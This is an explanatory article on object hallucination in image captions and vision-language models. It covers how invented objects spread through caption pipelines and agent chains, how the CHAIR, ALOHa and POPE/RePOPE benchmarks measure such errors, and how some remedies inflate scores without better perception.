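# Object hallucination in image captions and how it spreads through pipelines of AI modules

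## What is an invented object, and what kind of system passes it on?

Object hallucination is an error in which text about an image names an object that the image does not contain. The term comes from work on image captioning, in which a program describes a picture in about a sentence. The error has wider consequences in AI systems that split their work between two models. The captioner describes the image, and the reasoner, a language model, answers questions or takes actions based on that description. A text-only reasoner never receives the image, so it has no way of its own to detect the captioner's errors. A hallucinated object is a mistake of perception rather than a deception, and it reaches the reasoner in the same fluent prose as the rest of the description.

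Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, begin with a photograph of a woman making a phone call. Neural Baby Talk, a competitive captioning model of the time, produced the sentence "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." There is no bench. A rival model called TopDown produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone," which is shorter and true. The bench is a perfectly sensible thing to find in such a picture, and that is typical: captioning models often invent objects that could well have been there. (CHAIR, the score that Rohrbach and colleagues devised for these errors, marks one of the sentence's three objects as false.)

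Suppose someone gives the bench caption to a text-only language model and asks whether the woman has somewhere to sit. The model will presumably answer yes, since she is on a bench, and that reasoning is valid. Given TopDown's caption, the same model would have had to guess or answer that it could not tell. An inspector who later read the exchange without the photograph would find no error, because the caption, question and answer are consistent.

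The captioner here is Neural Baby Talk. Most captioners today are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. In a caption pipeline, a captioner passes its text to a reasoner. The inspector is a text-only overseer, a person or model that checks the system by reading its text and never sees the image.

### Inventions, omissions and reasoning errors

A captioner can also make mistakes about objects that are in the image. Attribute hallucination is text that gives a real object a property it lacks, such as the wrong colour, number or state. For example, a caption might describe a black phone as white, or two phones as three. Relation hallucination is text that puts real objects into a relation they do not have, such as placing a phone on a table beside the woman when it is in her hand. These kinds of hallucination tend to occur together, because a caption has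 to place an invented object somewhere. The caption that invented the bench also described the woman as sitting on it.

Omitting an object is a different fault from inventing one. TopDown's caption mentions only the woman and her phone, so it is incomplete but not false. Rohrbach and colleagues treat omission as less serious because a caption is a summary. They point to a film-description contest whose human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. Among visually impaired people, who have a practical stake in automatic captions, some prefer coverage and others correctness.

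A reasoner can still give a false answer when a caption merely omits a detail. In *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a caption about a man flying through the air on a snowboard and asked for the colour of his jacket. The caption didn't mention the colour. GPT-3 answered black, but the jacket was red. The reasoner introduced the false detail by filling the gap with a likely value. When another caption didn't describe a bedroom's walls, GPT-3 answered white, the usual colour, and was correct. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the caption contained the information. Captions generally contain much less information than the image. On the dataset these questions came from, people scored 57.5% with the question and a caption, and 83.3% with the question and the image.

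When a caption omits an object, a careful reasoner may notice that information is missing. Qiao, Duan and colleagues built *Prism* (2024), a system that separates perception from reasoning to measure each, and found that language models often declined to answer when the description held too few clues. If the caption instead includes an invented bench, the reasoner has an answer to the question about sitting and no reason to decline.

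Reasoning errors come later still, when the description is right but the reasoner draws the wrong conclusion. In *CAPSTONE*, Hossain, Ridoy and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline in which conventional vision programs, such as an object detector, compile a text report for a language model. They tested it on 100 yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures and sorted its ten mistakes by cause. The vision programs caused six; in one, the detector missed a bed and the language model followed the report. The language model caused three, as when the report listed two standing people and the model answered that there was no person. The last mistake was mixed. The report contained a plate and the colour brown, and the language model concluded that there was a sandwich. By the definition above, the sandwich is also an object hallucination, although the reasoner invented it.

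Hossain and colleagues could sort these cases because they knew what each picture contained. The method doesn't work without that knowledge, because a detector's output is the same whether it missed a bed or there was no bed in the picture.

### Three arrangements

What happens to an invented object depends on which models in the system receive the image. In the **caption-only arrangement**, the reasoner's only information about the image is the captioner's text. The bench story, the red jacket and the missed bed are all examples of this arrangement. The text can be more than a single caption. In *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a small vision-language model and a text-only reasoner exchange messages for up to five turns, and the reasoner can ask for details it lacks. The vision model's replies are still "the sole communication channel" between the reasoner and the image,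 although the roles are not completely separate, because the vision model writes the final answer after the conversation. *Decoupling Reasoning and Perception* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar design, in which a language model asks a multimodal model for each visual fact as its reasoning requires it.

In the **caption-plus-image arrangement**, the reasoner receives both the picture and the description. Sometimes one vision-language model does both jobs, writing the description and then reasoning from it with the picture still available. If the description states that there is a bench and the picture shows none, the reasoner could use the picture to catch the error, but it may rely on the description instead.

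In an **agent chain**, several models work in turn, each reading what the earlier ones wrote. Some or all of them may also have the image. In *Visual Multi-Agent System*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) study chains in which every agent is a vision-language model that can access the image. One agent's false statement about the image still spreads, because later agents tend to treat earlier text as strong evidence. Yu and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, a term that more generally covers any case in which a model repeats or builds on an earlier false statement that it would have rejected if asked about it separately. They argue that improving each agent's vision would not fully solve the problem, because any remaining errors would still pass down the chain. If a chain began with the bench sentence, a second agent might add that the woman is resting and a third that she is waiting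 for somebody, and both additions would depend on the bench.

### Where caption pipelines came from

Caption pipelines built on large language models go back at least to 2021, when GPT-3 could write and answer questions but could not take an image as input. Yang and colleagues' system, PICa, therefore used a captioning model to describe the image in text, and some versions added tags from a commercial image-tagging service. PICa gave GPT-3 an instruction, up to sixteen worked examples, the caption and then the question, and GPT-3 continued the text. One caption described people with umbrellas in a parking lot in the snow. Asked for the warmest temperature at which such weather can happen, GPT-3 answered 32 degrees, combining the snow in the caption with its own knowledge of the freezing point. This approach beat the best systems trained on all of the test's training data. Yang and colleagues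 describe it as the first use of GPT-3 for a task that involves images.

A year later, *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022), from a group at Google, turned this approach into a general method. It connected ready-made models for images, sound and text by having them exchange ordinary language, with no further training. One demonstration used a simulated robot arm. An object detector listed the blocks and bowls in the scene, a language model turned the list and a person's request into steps, and a separate control program carried them out. Another demonstration used first-person video. The system captioned key moments, assembled the captions into a log of the day, and had a language model answer questions from the log, such as when the wearer last drank coffee. Unlike the captions that Rohrbach and colleagues studied, these were input for another model. In the robot demonstration,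 if the detector had invented a block, the language model could have written a step for picking it up.

The captioner in *Socratic Models* was itself a small pipeline. A vision model ranked the places and objects most likely to be in the picture, GPT-3 wrote several candidate captions from the rankings, and the vision model chose the one that best matched the picture. The wording therefore came from a language model that received no image. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that the captions often missed attributes, such as the colour of a shirt or a facial expression, and how objects were related to one another.

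By 2026 the caption-only arrangement had become a commercial product. The Chinese company Z.ai offers a coding model that takes only text as input, according to its documentation page *GLM-5.3*. Subscribers to the company's coding plan also get a vision tool, documented under the title *Vision MCP Server*. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for AI applications to call outside tools.) When a user names an image file in the conversation, the tool processes the image and returns a description. It can also read the text in a screenshot, compare two versions of a user interface, or diagnose an error message from a picture of it and propose a fix. The tool's page advises users to save the picture in a local folder and refer to it by name, because most applications that can call the tool would send a pasted picture straight to the model's own interface, bypassing the tool.

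Some families of text models are beginning to include models that accept images directly. According to Z.ai's *Model Overview*, GLM-5.3-Flash, the model behind the company's vision tool, is the first in its series to handle images natively. *Be My Eyes* used DeepSeek-R1 as its text-only reasoner, and in August 2026 DeepSeek released an experimental version of a newer model that accepts images directly. Such models remove one reason for using caption-only pipelines, but they don't change agent chains, in which models that can process images still read one another's descriptions.

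### Why people build them

The people who build these systems give several reasons for separating the vision model from the reasoner, some more convincing than others. One is that each part can be replaced separately. Huang and colleagues replaced their vision model with one from another family, and for medical questions with one that specialises in medical images, and kept the same reasoners in each case. A second reason is that a strong text model can work on images without further training. In *Be My Eyes*, only the small vision model needed training, on about 12,000 synthetic questions with their conversations, and the much larger reasoner did not change. Huang and colleagues add that language models trained to take images often reason less well than their text-only counterparts.

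Saving money is a limited reason to choose the pipeline built by Hossain and colleagues. They estimate that it costs about $17,300 per billion images to run, a third less than a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters but only 6% less than one with 3 billion, which is closer to it in size.

The reason most relevant to oversight is that people can read what passes between the modules. A caption pipeline passes on information from the image as sentences, while a single vision-language model carries it internally as long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues describe "an interpretable window, through language" into the system's behavior, which even non-experts can use. Hossain and colleagues aim their design at retail, healthcare and finance, industries they believe need systems that an auditor can examine piece by piece.

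These designs don't ensure that the sentences are true. To produce training data, Huang and colleagues had the vision-language model GPT-4o play both captioner and reasoner, up to eight times for each question, and kept a conversation that reached the correct answer. This filter checks only the answer, so a conversation containing an invented detail would pass as long as the detail didn't make the answer wrong. When they analysed the finished system's errors, they also found a sizeable group of questions that a model that takes images as input answered correctly by itself but the pipeline got wrong. They judged that these failures often came from mistakes in perception or communication.

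The sentence about the bench is as easy to read as the true one, and more detailed. An overseer who reads it learns exactly what information the reasoner had, but not whether the photograph contains a bench. The question is how much anyone can find out about that without looking at the photograph.

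## How does CHAIR count invented objects in a caption?

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) finds invented objects by comparing a caption with annotations that people made of the photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues built the score on MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. People outlined and labelled objects of 80 types in these photographs and wrote at least five captions for each one. CHAIR can measure how often a captioner invents objects on an annotated test set, but it can't check the caption of a photograph that nobody has annotated.

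### From words to objects

A short program computes the score by matching words. It splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars, so that "benches" becomes "bench". It then looks up each word in a list of synonyms that maps everyday words to the 80 MSCOCO object types. "Player", for example, counts as a person. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains that "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" all count as a dog. Without the list, the program would count "dog" as invented wherever the annotators had written "puppy". The program handles compounds separately so that "hot dog", which is one of the 80 types, doesn't also count as a dog. It ignores words that match none of the types, such as "sky".

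The program also needs a list of what the picture contains. It counts an object as present if it appears in either the annotators' labels or the captions people wrote for the picture. MSCOCO has a label for "dining table" but none for coffee tables or side tables, which people usually call a "table". With the labels alone, the program would count a correctly reported coffee table as an invented dining table. With the human captions alone, it could count a real but unremarkable chair as invented, because people leave out much of what they see. Rohrbach and colleagues tried each source by itself and got higher hallucination rates, which they judged to be incorrect.

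Any object in the caption that appears in neither source counts as invented. There are two scores:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of invented objects}}{\text{number of objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of captions with an invented object}}{\text{number of captions}}$$

The letters stand for "instance" and "sentence". In 2018 a caption was one sentence long, but researchers now apply CHAIR_s to whole paragraphs.

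The bench caption mentions a woman (counted as a person), a cell phone and a bench. One of the three is false, so CHAIR_i is 0.33. CHAIR_s is 1 because the caption contains at least one false object. TopDown's caption scores 0 on both. In a caption pipeline, CHAIR_s corresponds to the share of descriptions that give the reasoner at least one false object, and CHAIR_i to the chance that a given mention is false.

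### How caption-quality scores can reward an invention

Developers had mostly judged captions by their similarity to captions that people wrote for the same picture. On CIDEr, a popular measure of this similarity, the bench caption scored 0.87 and the accurate one scored 0.54. The bench caption also scored higher on SPICE, another such measure, and slightly lower on METEOR, a third. All three measures penalise wrong words, but a caption with enough right words can still score well.

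Rohrbach and colleagues also modified TopDown so that it could not use words for MSCOCO objects absent from the picture. For one photograph of a bed, the ordinary model wrote that a cat was sitting on the bed, and the modified one described a bed with a blanket and a pillow. The photograph contained no cat, but the first caption scored 0.70 on CIDEr and the second 0.53. SPICE scored the second caption higher. Across the captions of three models, the correlation between a caption's CIDEr score and the absence of invented objects was only 0.19 to 0.26.

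This matters most when developers train a model to raise its CIDEr score, which was a common final step at the time. Such training raised TopDown's average CIDEr from 1.08 to 1.17, but it also raised the share of its captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Across the five models that Rohrbach and colleagues compared with and without CIDEr training, this share rose for three, stayed the same for one and fell slightly for one. Training that instead rewarded captions for being hard to tell from human ones lowered both the CIDEr score and the hallucination rate of another model.

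In that 2018 comparison, the share of captions containing an invented object ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% across models. Neural Baby Talk, the model that added the nonexistent bench to its caption, had the lowest rate. These are historical figures for small models that wrote captions of about nine words.

Dai and colleagues repeated the CIDEr comparison with larger models, which had learned from millions of pictures with text. CIDEr training raised VinVL Base's CHAIR_s only from 10.0% to 10.9% on MSCOCO. On NoCaps, a set of pictures with many objects that MSCOCO lacks, CHAIR_s rose from 21.2% to 32.1%, even though the CIDEr score improved. The strongest model they tested, OFA Large, invented slightly less on MSCOCO after the training and slightly more on NoCaps. Before CIDEr training, OFA described a dresser with "a bunch of drawers"; afterwards it added a mirror that wasn't there. Dai and colleagues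 suspect that the training encourages models to risk plausible but unsupported details. Someone who picks a captioner for a pipeline by its CIDEr score could therefore get one that passes on more false objects, especially if the pipeline's pictures differ from the training pictures.

CHAIR supplements measures of caption quality but does not replace them. Rohrbach and colleagues had people rate captions from five models for 500 pictures. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with the ratings, and combining it with CHAIR_s raised the correlation to 0.32.

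### The effect of length

A caption that mentions more objects has more chances to include an invented one. If each mention has a 5% chance of being false and errors are independent, a caption with *n* mentions has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of containing at least one invention. That is 14% for 3 mentions and 46% for 12. CHAIR_i is 5% in both cases, so two captioners with the same error rate per mention can have very different values of CHAIR_s.

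Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* that objects first mentioned late in a description were more often invented, for every model they examined. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no obvious link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate, but all their captions were short. Even in these, invented objects tended to come towards the end, on average at the sixth word of nine.

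Caption length became a serious problem for CHAIR with vision-language models, which can write anything from a phrase to several paragraphs. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave five of these models two prompts that mean nearly the same thing. One of the models, LLaVA, had a CHAIR_s of 32.7% with "Generate a short caption of the image" and 62.7% with "Provide a brief description of the given image". Its captions were about 40% longer with the second prompt, and its CHAIR_i rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

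By a rough calculation, longer captions explain perhaps a third of the rise in CHAIR_s, and most of it came from less reliable mentions. If errors are independent, LLaVA's scores under the "short caption" prompt imply about 3.6 counted objects per caption. Captions 40% longer would contain about 5. At the old error rate of 10.5%, they would give a CHAIR_s of 43%. At the new rate of 18.8%, they would give 65%, close to the 62.7% that Li and colleagues measured.

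When asked for a "brief description", MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest captions of any model tested, but its CHAIR_s was 31.5%, half of LLaVA's. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words with either prompt, and its CHAIR_s stayed below 4%. Changing the prompt also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT on CHAIR_i. Li and colleagues concluded that CHAIR was too unstable for such models and devised POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions instead.

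Many researchers kept CHAIR and tried to control caption length. *OPERA* (2023), which proposed a way to reduce hallucination, reported scores at limits of 64 and 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) adopted the same limits to offset the influence of output length and prompt wording, and *VIGOR* (November 2026) still used them. However, *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) allowed 140 tokens. Two models with the same limit may still write descriptions of different lengths, because the limit only sets a maximum.

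### Scores for recent models

Recent CHAIR scores often come from papers that propose a remedy for hallucination and test the unmodified model for comparison. The table shows the unmodified models' scores from three such papers, *SAKED* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026), *HIME* (Akl, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) and *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A dash marks a setting that the paper does not give beside its scores.

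| Model | Prompt | Token limit | CHAIR_s (%) | CHAIR_i (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | – | 64 | 20.4 | 7.1 | Akl and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5 | "Please help me describe the image in detail." | 512 | 48.3 | 14.1 | Xiao and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5 | "Please describe the image in detail" | – | 49.2 | 14.1 | *SAKED* |
| LLaVA-NeXT | "Please help me describe the image in detail." | 512 | 40.7 | 12.1 | Xiao and colleagues |
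| Qwen2.5-VL | "Please describe the image in detail" | – | 40.0 | 9.8 | *SAKED* |
| InternVL3 | "Please describe the image in detail" | – | 31.6 | 7.8 | *SAKED* |
| Qwen2-VL-8B | – | – | 20.8 | 5.4 | Akl and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | – | 8.4 | 4.6 | Akl and colleagues |

Researchers still often use LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, as a point of comparison. Its CHAIR_s is 20.4% in one row and more than twice that in two others, so a score means little without its settings. Comparisons within one paper are safer. In *SAKED*, InternVL3, a 2025 model, did clearly better than LLaVA-1.5, but almost a third of its detailed descriptions still contained an invented object. In Akl and colleagues' results, Qwen3-VL, also from 2025, did much better than Qwen2-VL.

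Qwen3-VL's low score does not hold for long descriptions. Chen and colleagues, who were testing methods for detecting invented objects, gave the model 5,000 MSCOCO pictures with the prompt "Describe this image in detail" and a limit of 512 tokens. They report the precision of guessing at random which objects are invented, which equals the share of objects that CHAIR marks as false. Their figures imply that this share is about 21% for Qwen3-VL, 15% for Gemma-4-E4B (a small Google model from 2026) and 25% for LLaVA-1.5.

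These shares are measured slightly differently from CHAIR_i, because Chen and colleagues counted each object only the first time a description mentioned it. This probably raises the share, since descriptions are more likely to repeat real objects than invented ones. That may be why their figure for LLaVA-1.5 is well above the 14.1% in the table. The counting difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4.6% and 21% for Qwen3-VL, whose descriptions were the longest in their test.

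All of these are fairly small models with downloadable weights. Chen and colleagues caution that frontier models may hallucinate at different rates.

### Errors in the count

CHAIR matches words without their context, so it can wrongly count an object as invented. Chen and colleagues give the example of a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to spend an afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as an invented object, even though the caption doesn't claim that anyone is there. The same happens when a caption quotes the word "cat" from a shirt. Qwen3-VL and InternVL2 appeared to invent oranges frequently, but Chen and colleagues read the captions and found that "orange" referred to the colour, so they removed the word from their main analysis.

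CHAIR also misses many errors. It checks only the 80 object types, and it can't detect mistakes within a type because the synonym list treats different words as the same object. A caption that calls a chihuahua a poodle passes, since both count as dogs. If a picture shows one person and the caption describes two, CHAIR counts no error, because "person" is on the list of objects present. As *OPERA* points out, the score does not cover errors about attributes, locations or relations, so a caption would keep its perfect score even if it called the woman's black phone white.

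CHAIR does not count omissions either, so a captioner can improve its score by mentioning less. Akl and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA-1.5 described a bedroom and invented a chair and a couch. An earlier method of editing the model's weights removed the invented chair from the description, but also the real bed. CHAIR would register only the improvement. AMBER, another test of hallucination, therefore includes a score called Cover, which *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) describes as the fraction of the picture's objects that the model mentions.

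### Beyond the 80 objects

The simplest way to extend CHAIR is to write a longer list. Dai and colleagues did this for NoCaps, where they grouped 600 classes of object into 139 categories. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, replaced the list with a language model. Their measure works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the visible objects from the caption, with any attributes, and does the same for the human captions of that picture. An object detector adds what it finds in the picture itself.
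2. The program prepares the two sets for comparison. It removes objects that the caption mentions only as possibilities, and it adds the plain noun for each phrase in the human captions. If a person wrote "white shirt", a caption may say "shirt" without penalty, but not "purple shirt".
3. A second model turns each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

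Each object receives a score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the object it was matched with, and a low score suggests that the object is invented. The caption's overall score is its lowest object score, so correct objects can't make up for a false one. Unlike CHAIR, this method accounts for how wrong an object is, so if the picture shows a dog, "wolf" lowers the score less than "potato" does.

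Petryk and colleagues tested how often each measure correctly identified a false object. On 400 captions that experts had checked by hand, ALOHa did so in 20.3% of the captions with errors and CHAIR in 6.7%. Both figures are low partly because the experts also marked wrong verbs and relations, which neither measure is designed to find. In the other two tests, a program had swapped one object in each caption for a similar one. CHAIR did much better when the swaps involved MSCOCO objects, finding 79% to ALOHa's 40%. On NoCaps pictures, ALOHa found 45% and CHAIR 14%. Matching against a fixed list therefore still works better when the list covers the objects in question.

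ALOHa also has weaknesses. It gave a high similarity score to an invented electric guitar because the reference captions mentioned an acoustic one. Its results can vary slightly from run to run, and they depend on a commercial language model that may change or disappear. It also needs human captions and performs worse when they leave out important details.

OpenCHAIR uses pictures from an image generator, so it can include a much greater variety of objects than MSCOCO has, according to the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). Each picture has a matching caption. The test extracts the objects from a captioner's description, and a language model classifies each one as real, hallucinated or uncertain. The score, as *AdaIAT* (2026) defines it, is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the total number of hallucinated and real ones, leaving out the uncertain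 cases. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) considers this more flexible and accurate than fixed lists of synonyms. However, a language model that relies on the matching caption cannot recognize real objects that the caption leaves out, such as a bench that the image generator added without being prompted to.

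## What does POPE measure by asking yes-or-no questions?

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) measures how accurately a vision-language model tells whether a named object is in a picture. For the photograph of the woman on the phone, a tester would ask "Is there a bench in the image?" and count a yes as a hallucination. Because the answer is a single word, the tester doesn't need CHAIR's list of synonyms, and caption length can't affect the score. The test by Li and colleagues has become a standard benchmark for object hallucination.

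### How the questions are made

The test uses 500 MSCOCO photographs, picked at random from those with several labelled objects. Each photograph comes with six questions, three about object types that the annotators labelled and three about types they did not. The annotators looked for all 80 object types in every photograph, so the test treats an unlabelled type as absent.

POPE has three versions, which share the questions about present objects and differ only in the absent ones. Imagine a photograph of a desk with a laptop, a mouse and a cup. All three versions could include "Is there a laptop in the image?" The questions about absent objects might be:

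- Random version: "Is there a zebra in the image?" A program picks any absent type at random.
- Popular version: "Is there a person in the image?" The program picks the absent types that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- Adversarial version: "Is there a keyboard in the image?" The program picks the absent types that most often appear together with the objects in the picture.

Li and colleagues designed the popular and adversarial versions after finding that models tend to hallucinate common objects and objects that usually appear with those in the image. Each version has 3,000 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. According to *Mask What Matters* (2026), a wider edition adds images from two question-answering datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, for a total of 27,000 questions.

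### The scores and the model that always says yes

All of POPE's scores come from four counts. A true positive (TP) is a "yes" about an object that is in the image, and a false positive (FP) is a "yes" about an object that isn't. A true negative (TN) is a "no" about an absent object, and a false negative (FN) is a "no" about a present one.

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + TN + FN} \qquad \text{yes-rate} = \frac{TP + FP}{TP + FP + TN + FN}$$

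$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of objects present that the model confirms. F1, the main score, is high only if both are high. Hallucinations are false positives. Unlike CHAIR, POPE also penalises a model for overlooking real objects, which it counts as false negatives.

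A model that answers yes to everything gets all 1,500 present objects right and all 1,500 absent ones wrong. Its accuracy and precision are 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. That may look like a mediocre but real result, although such a model needs no picture at all. Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 scored almost exactly this:

| Model | F1, random (%) | F1, popular (%) | F1, adversarial (%) | Yes-rate, adversarial (%) |
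|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 89.3 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 69.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| LLaVA | 68.7 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 68.1 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100.0 |

InstructBLIP's recall was about the same in the random and adversarial versions, so its F1 fell almost entirely because of false positives. Its published precision and yes-rate imply that it said yes to about 16% of the absent objects in the random version (like a zebra on the desk) and 45% in the adversarial one (like a keyboard).

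Li and colleagues argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. They asked LLaVA POPE's question in four wordings, and F1 had a mean of 67.4 and a standard deviation of 0.78 points. With four wordings of a request for a caption, CHAIR_i had a mean of 13.9 and a standard deviation of 3.22 points. But LLaVA was a poor choice for this comparison because it answered yes to nearly everything, and a model that does so gets an F1 of 66.7% whatever the wording. One of the four wordings gave exactly 66.67%.

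Results for the same model can also differ a lot between papers. Li and colleagues measured 77.8% accuracy for MiniGPT-4 on the random version. *HALC* (2024) reports 61.0% accuracy and 98% recall, so its MiniGPT-4 answered yes far more often. The two papers may have used different versions of the model or different settings.

### Wrong labels

POPE inherits the mistakes in MSCOCO's labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs and agree on every answer. Of the questions whose official answer was yes, 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley on a plate as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The official no answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. In the wrong ones, the annotators had missed things that are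 hard to see, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. CHAIR relies on the same labels, so a caption that called the parsley broccoli would pass there too.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models on both the original and the corrected sets. The table shows the scores of seven of these models, averaged over the three versions of the test. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of questions about absent objects that the model answered with yes.

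| Model | F1 on POPE (%), rank | F1 on RePOPE (%), rank | False yes on RePOPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1, 1st | 91.3, 10th | 13.9 |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0, 2nd | 94.1, 3rd | 5.0 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9, 3rd | 94.2, 1st | 5.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7, 4th | 91.1, 12th | 13.1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8, 11th | 88.2, 17th | 20.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7, 12th | 94.1, 2nd | 3.9 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4, 14th | 92.9, 4th | 2.9 |

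The original labels favoured models that readily answer yes. Such a model gets credit for confirming the mislabelled broccoli, while a model that correctly answers no loses a point. As a result, the top model on POPE answered yes to absent objects more than three times as often as the model ranked 12th.

Even with correct labels, F1 reflects both hallucinated objects and missed ones. PaliGemma2-3B had the lowest rate of false yes answers in the table but ranked fourth on F1 because it missed more of the objects that were there. Someone choosing a captioner mainly to keep false objects out of a pipeline would do better to compare rates of false yes answers.

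Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the picture and examines details for others. By POPE's labels, 234 of its single-look answers were wrong. By RePOPE's corrected labels, 137 of these were right, and another 41 were removed as ambiguous. The remaining 56, about a quarter, were still wrong.

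To use POPE on photographs that nobody has annotated, Li and colleagues also built questions from the labels produced by SEEM, a program that outlines and names the objects in a picture. InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA ranked in the same order as they had with human labels, but most scores fell. MiniGPT-4's adversarial F1 dropped from 71.4% to 62.7%, which Li and colleagues attribute to SEEM's finer division of the picture into objects. If SEEM misses or misnames an object, the test will contain a wrong label.

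### Current scores

Open-weight models now answer most POPE questions correctly. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on 300 of the questions, and their accuracy ranged from 94% to 98%. With so few questions, an accuracy of 96% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so most of the differences between these models could be due to chance.

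Models have the least room to improve on the random version. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected its labels, false positives nearly doubled for most models. Hardly any of the randomly chosen absent objects had been mislabelled, so the additional errors came mainly from questions like the one about the scooter, where the official answer had been yes. The models rarely said yes to out-of-place objects, such as a zebra on a desk, but they did confuse things that look alike. The adversarial version is harder, and the best F1 on its corrected labels was 93.1%. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding other tests, such as DASH-B, which has a similar design but harder questions about absent objects.

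### Higher scores without better vision

Researchers often use POPE to test remedies for hallucination, but a remedy can raise the score without making the model better at recognizing objects in images. The model assigns a probability to yes and to no for each question. If it has been answering no too often, a remedy that makes yes slightly more likely for every question will raise its accuracy.

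*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports this effect in contrastive decoding, a popular family of remedies. These methods run the model a second time on a degraded input, such as the picture with noise added, and use the difference between the two runs to suppress words that don't depend on the picture. One such method, Visual Contrastive Decoding, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's random version from 87.1% to 88.6% and its yes-rate from 39.2% to 46.4%, closer to the correct 50%. On the adversarial questions for GQA, where the model already answered yes too often, it raised the yes-rate from 54.0% to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question gave gains similar to contrastive decoding's.

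Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, added the same constant to LLaVA-1.5's preference for yes on all 9,000 MSCOCO questions, so the change used no information about any picture. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three contrastive methods they tested. They picked it by trying many constants on the test itself, which slightly inflates the gain, but the result still shows that a gain of this size needn't come from better perception.

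The way a model chooses its words also affects its score. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely answer, while sampling picks at random according to the probabilities. Yin and colleagues give the example of a picture without a cell phone, for which LLaVA-1.5 assigned "yes" a probability of 8.8%. Greedy decoding always gives the right answer in this case, while sampling gives the wrong one about one time in eleven. Contrastive methods usually include a rule that discards unlikely words, which makes sampling behave much like greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues found that under sampling, this rule alone accounts for nearly all of these methods' improvement.

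This makes some large gains harder to interpret. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (Fieback, Balar and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 gains of up to 23 points over ordinary sampling. The method combines a trained detector of hallucinated words with the rule against unlikely words, so some of the gain may come from the rule. The rule can't explain the whole gain, because the method usually beat two older ones that have the same rule. In free descriptions, the method lowered the hallucination rate by at most 5.7 points.

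### Tests with the picture removed or altered

The language prior (what a model expects from text, whatever the image shows) is not enough to answer POPE's questions well. When Lan and colleagues replaced the picture with a black one, six of the seven models fell to 50% or 51%, and Gemma-3-12B fell to 57%. In a variant that also allowed the sensible answer, "unknown", most of the models said no to nearly every question. Only InternVL3 ever chose "unknown", for 11% of the questions.

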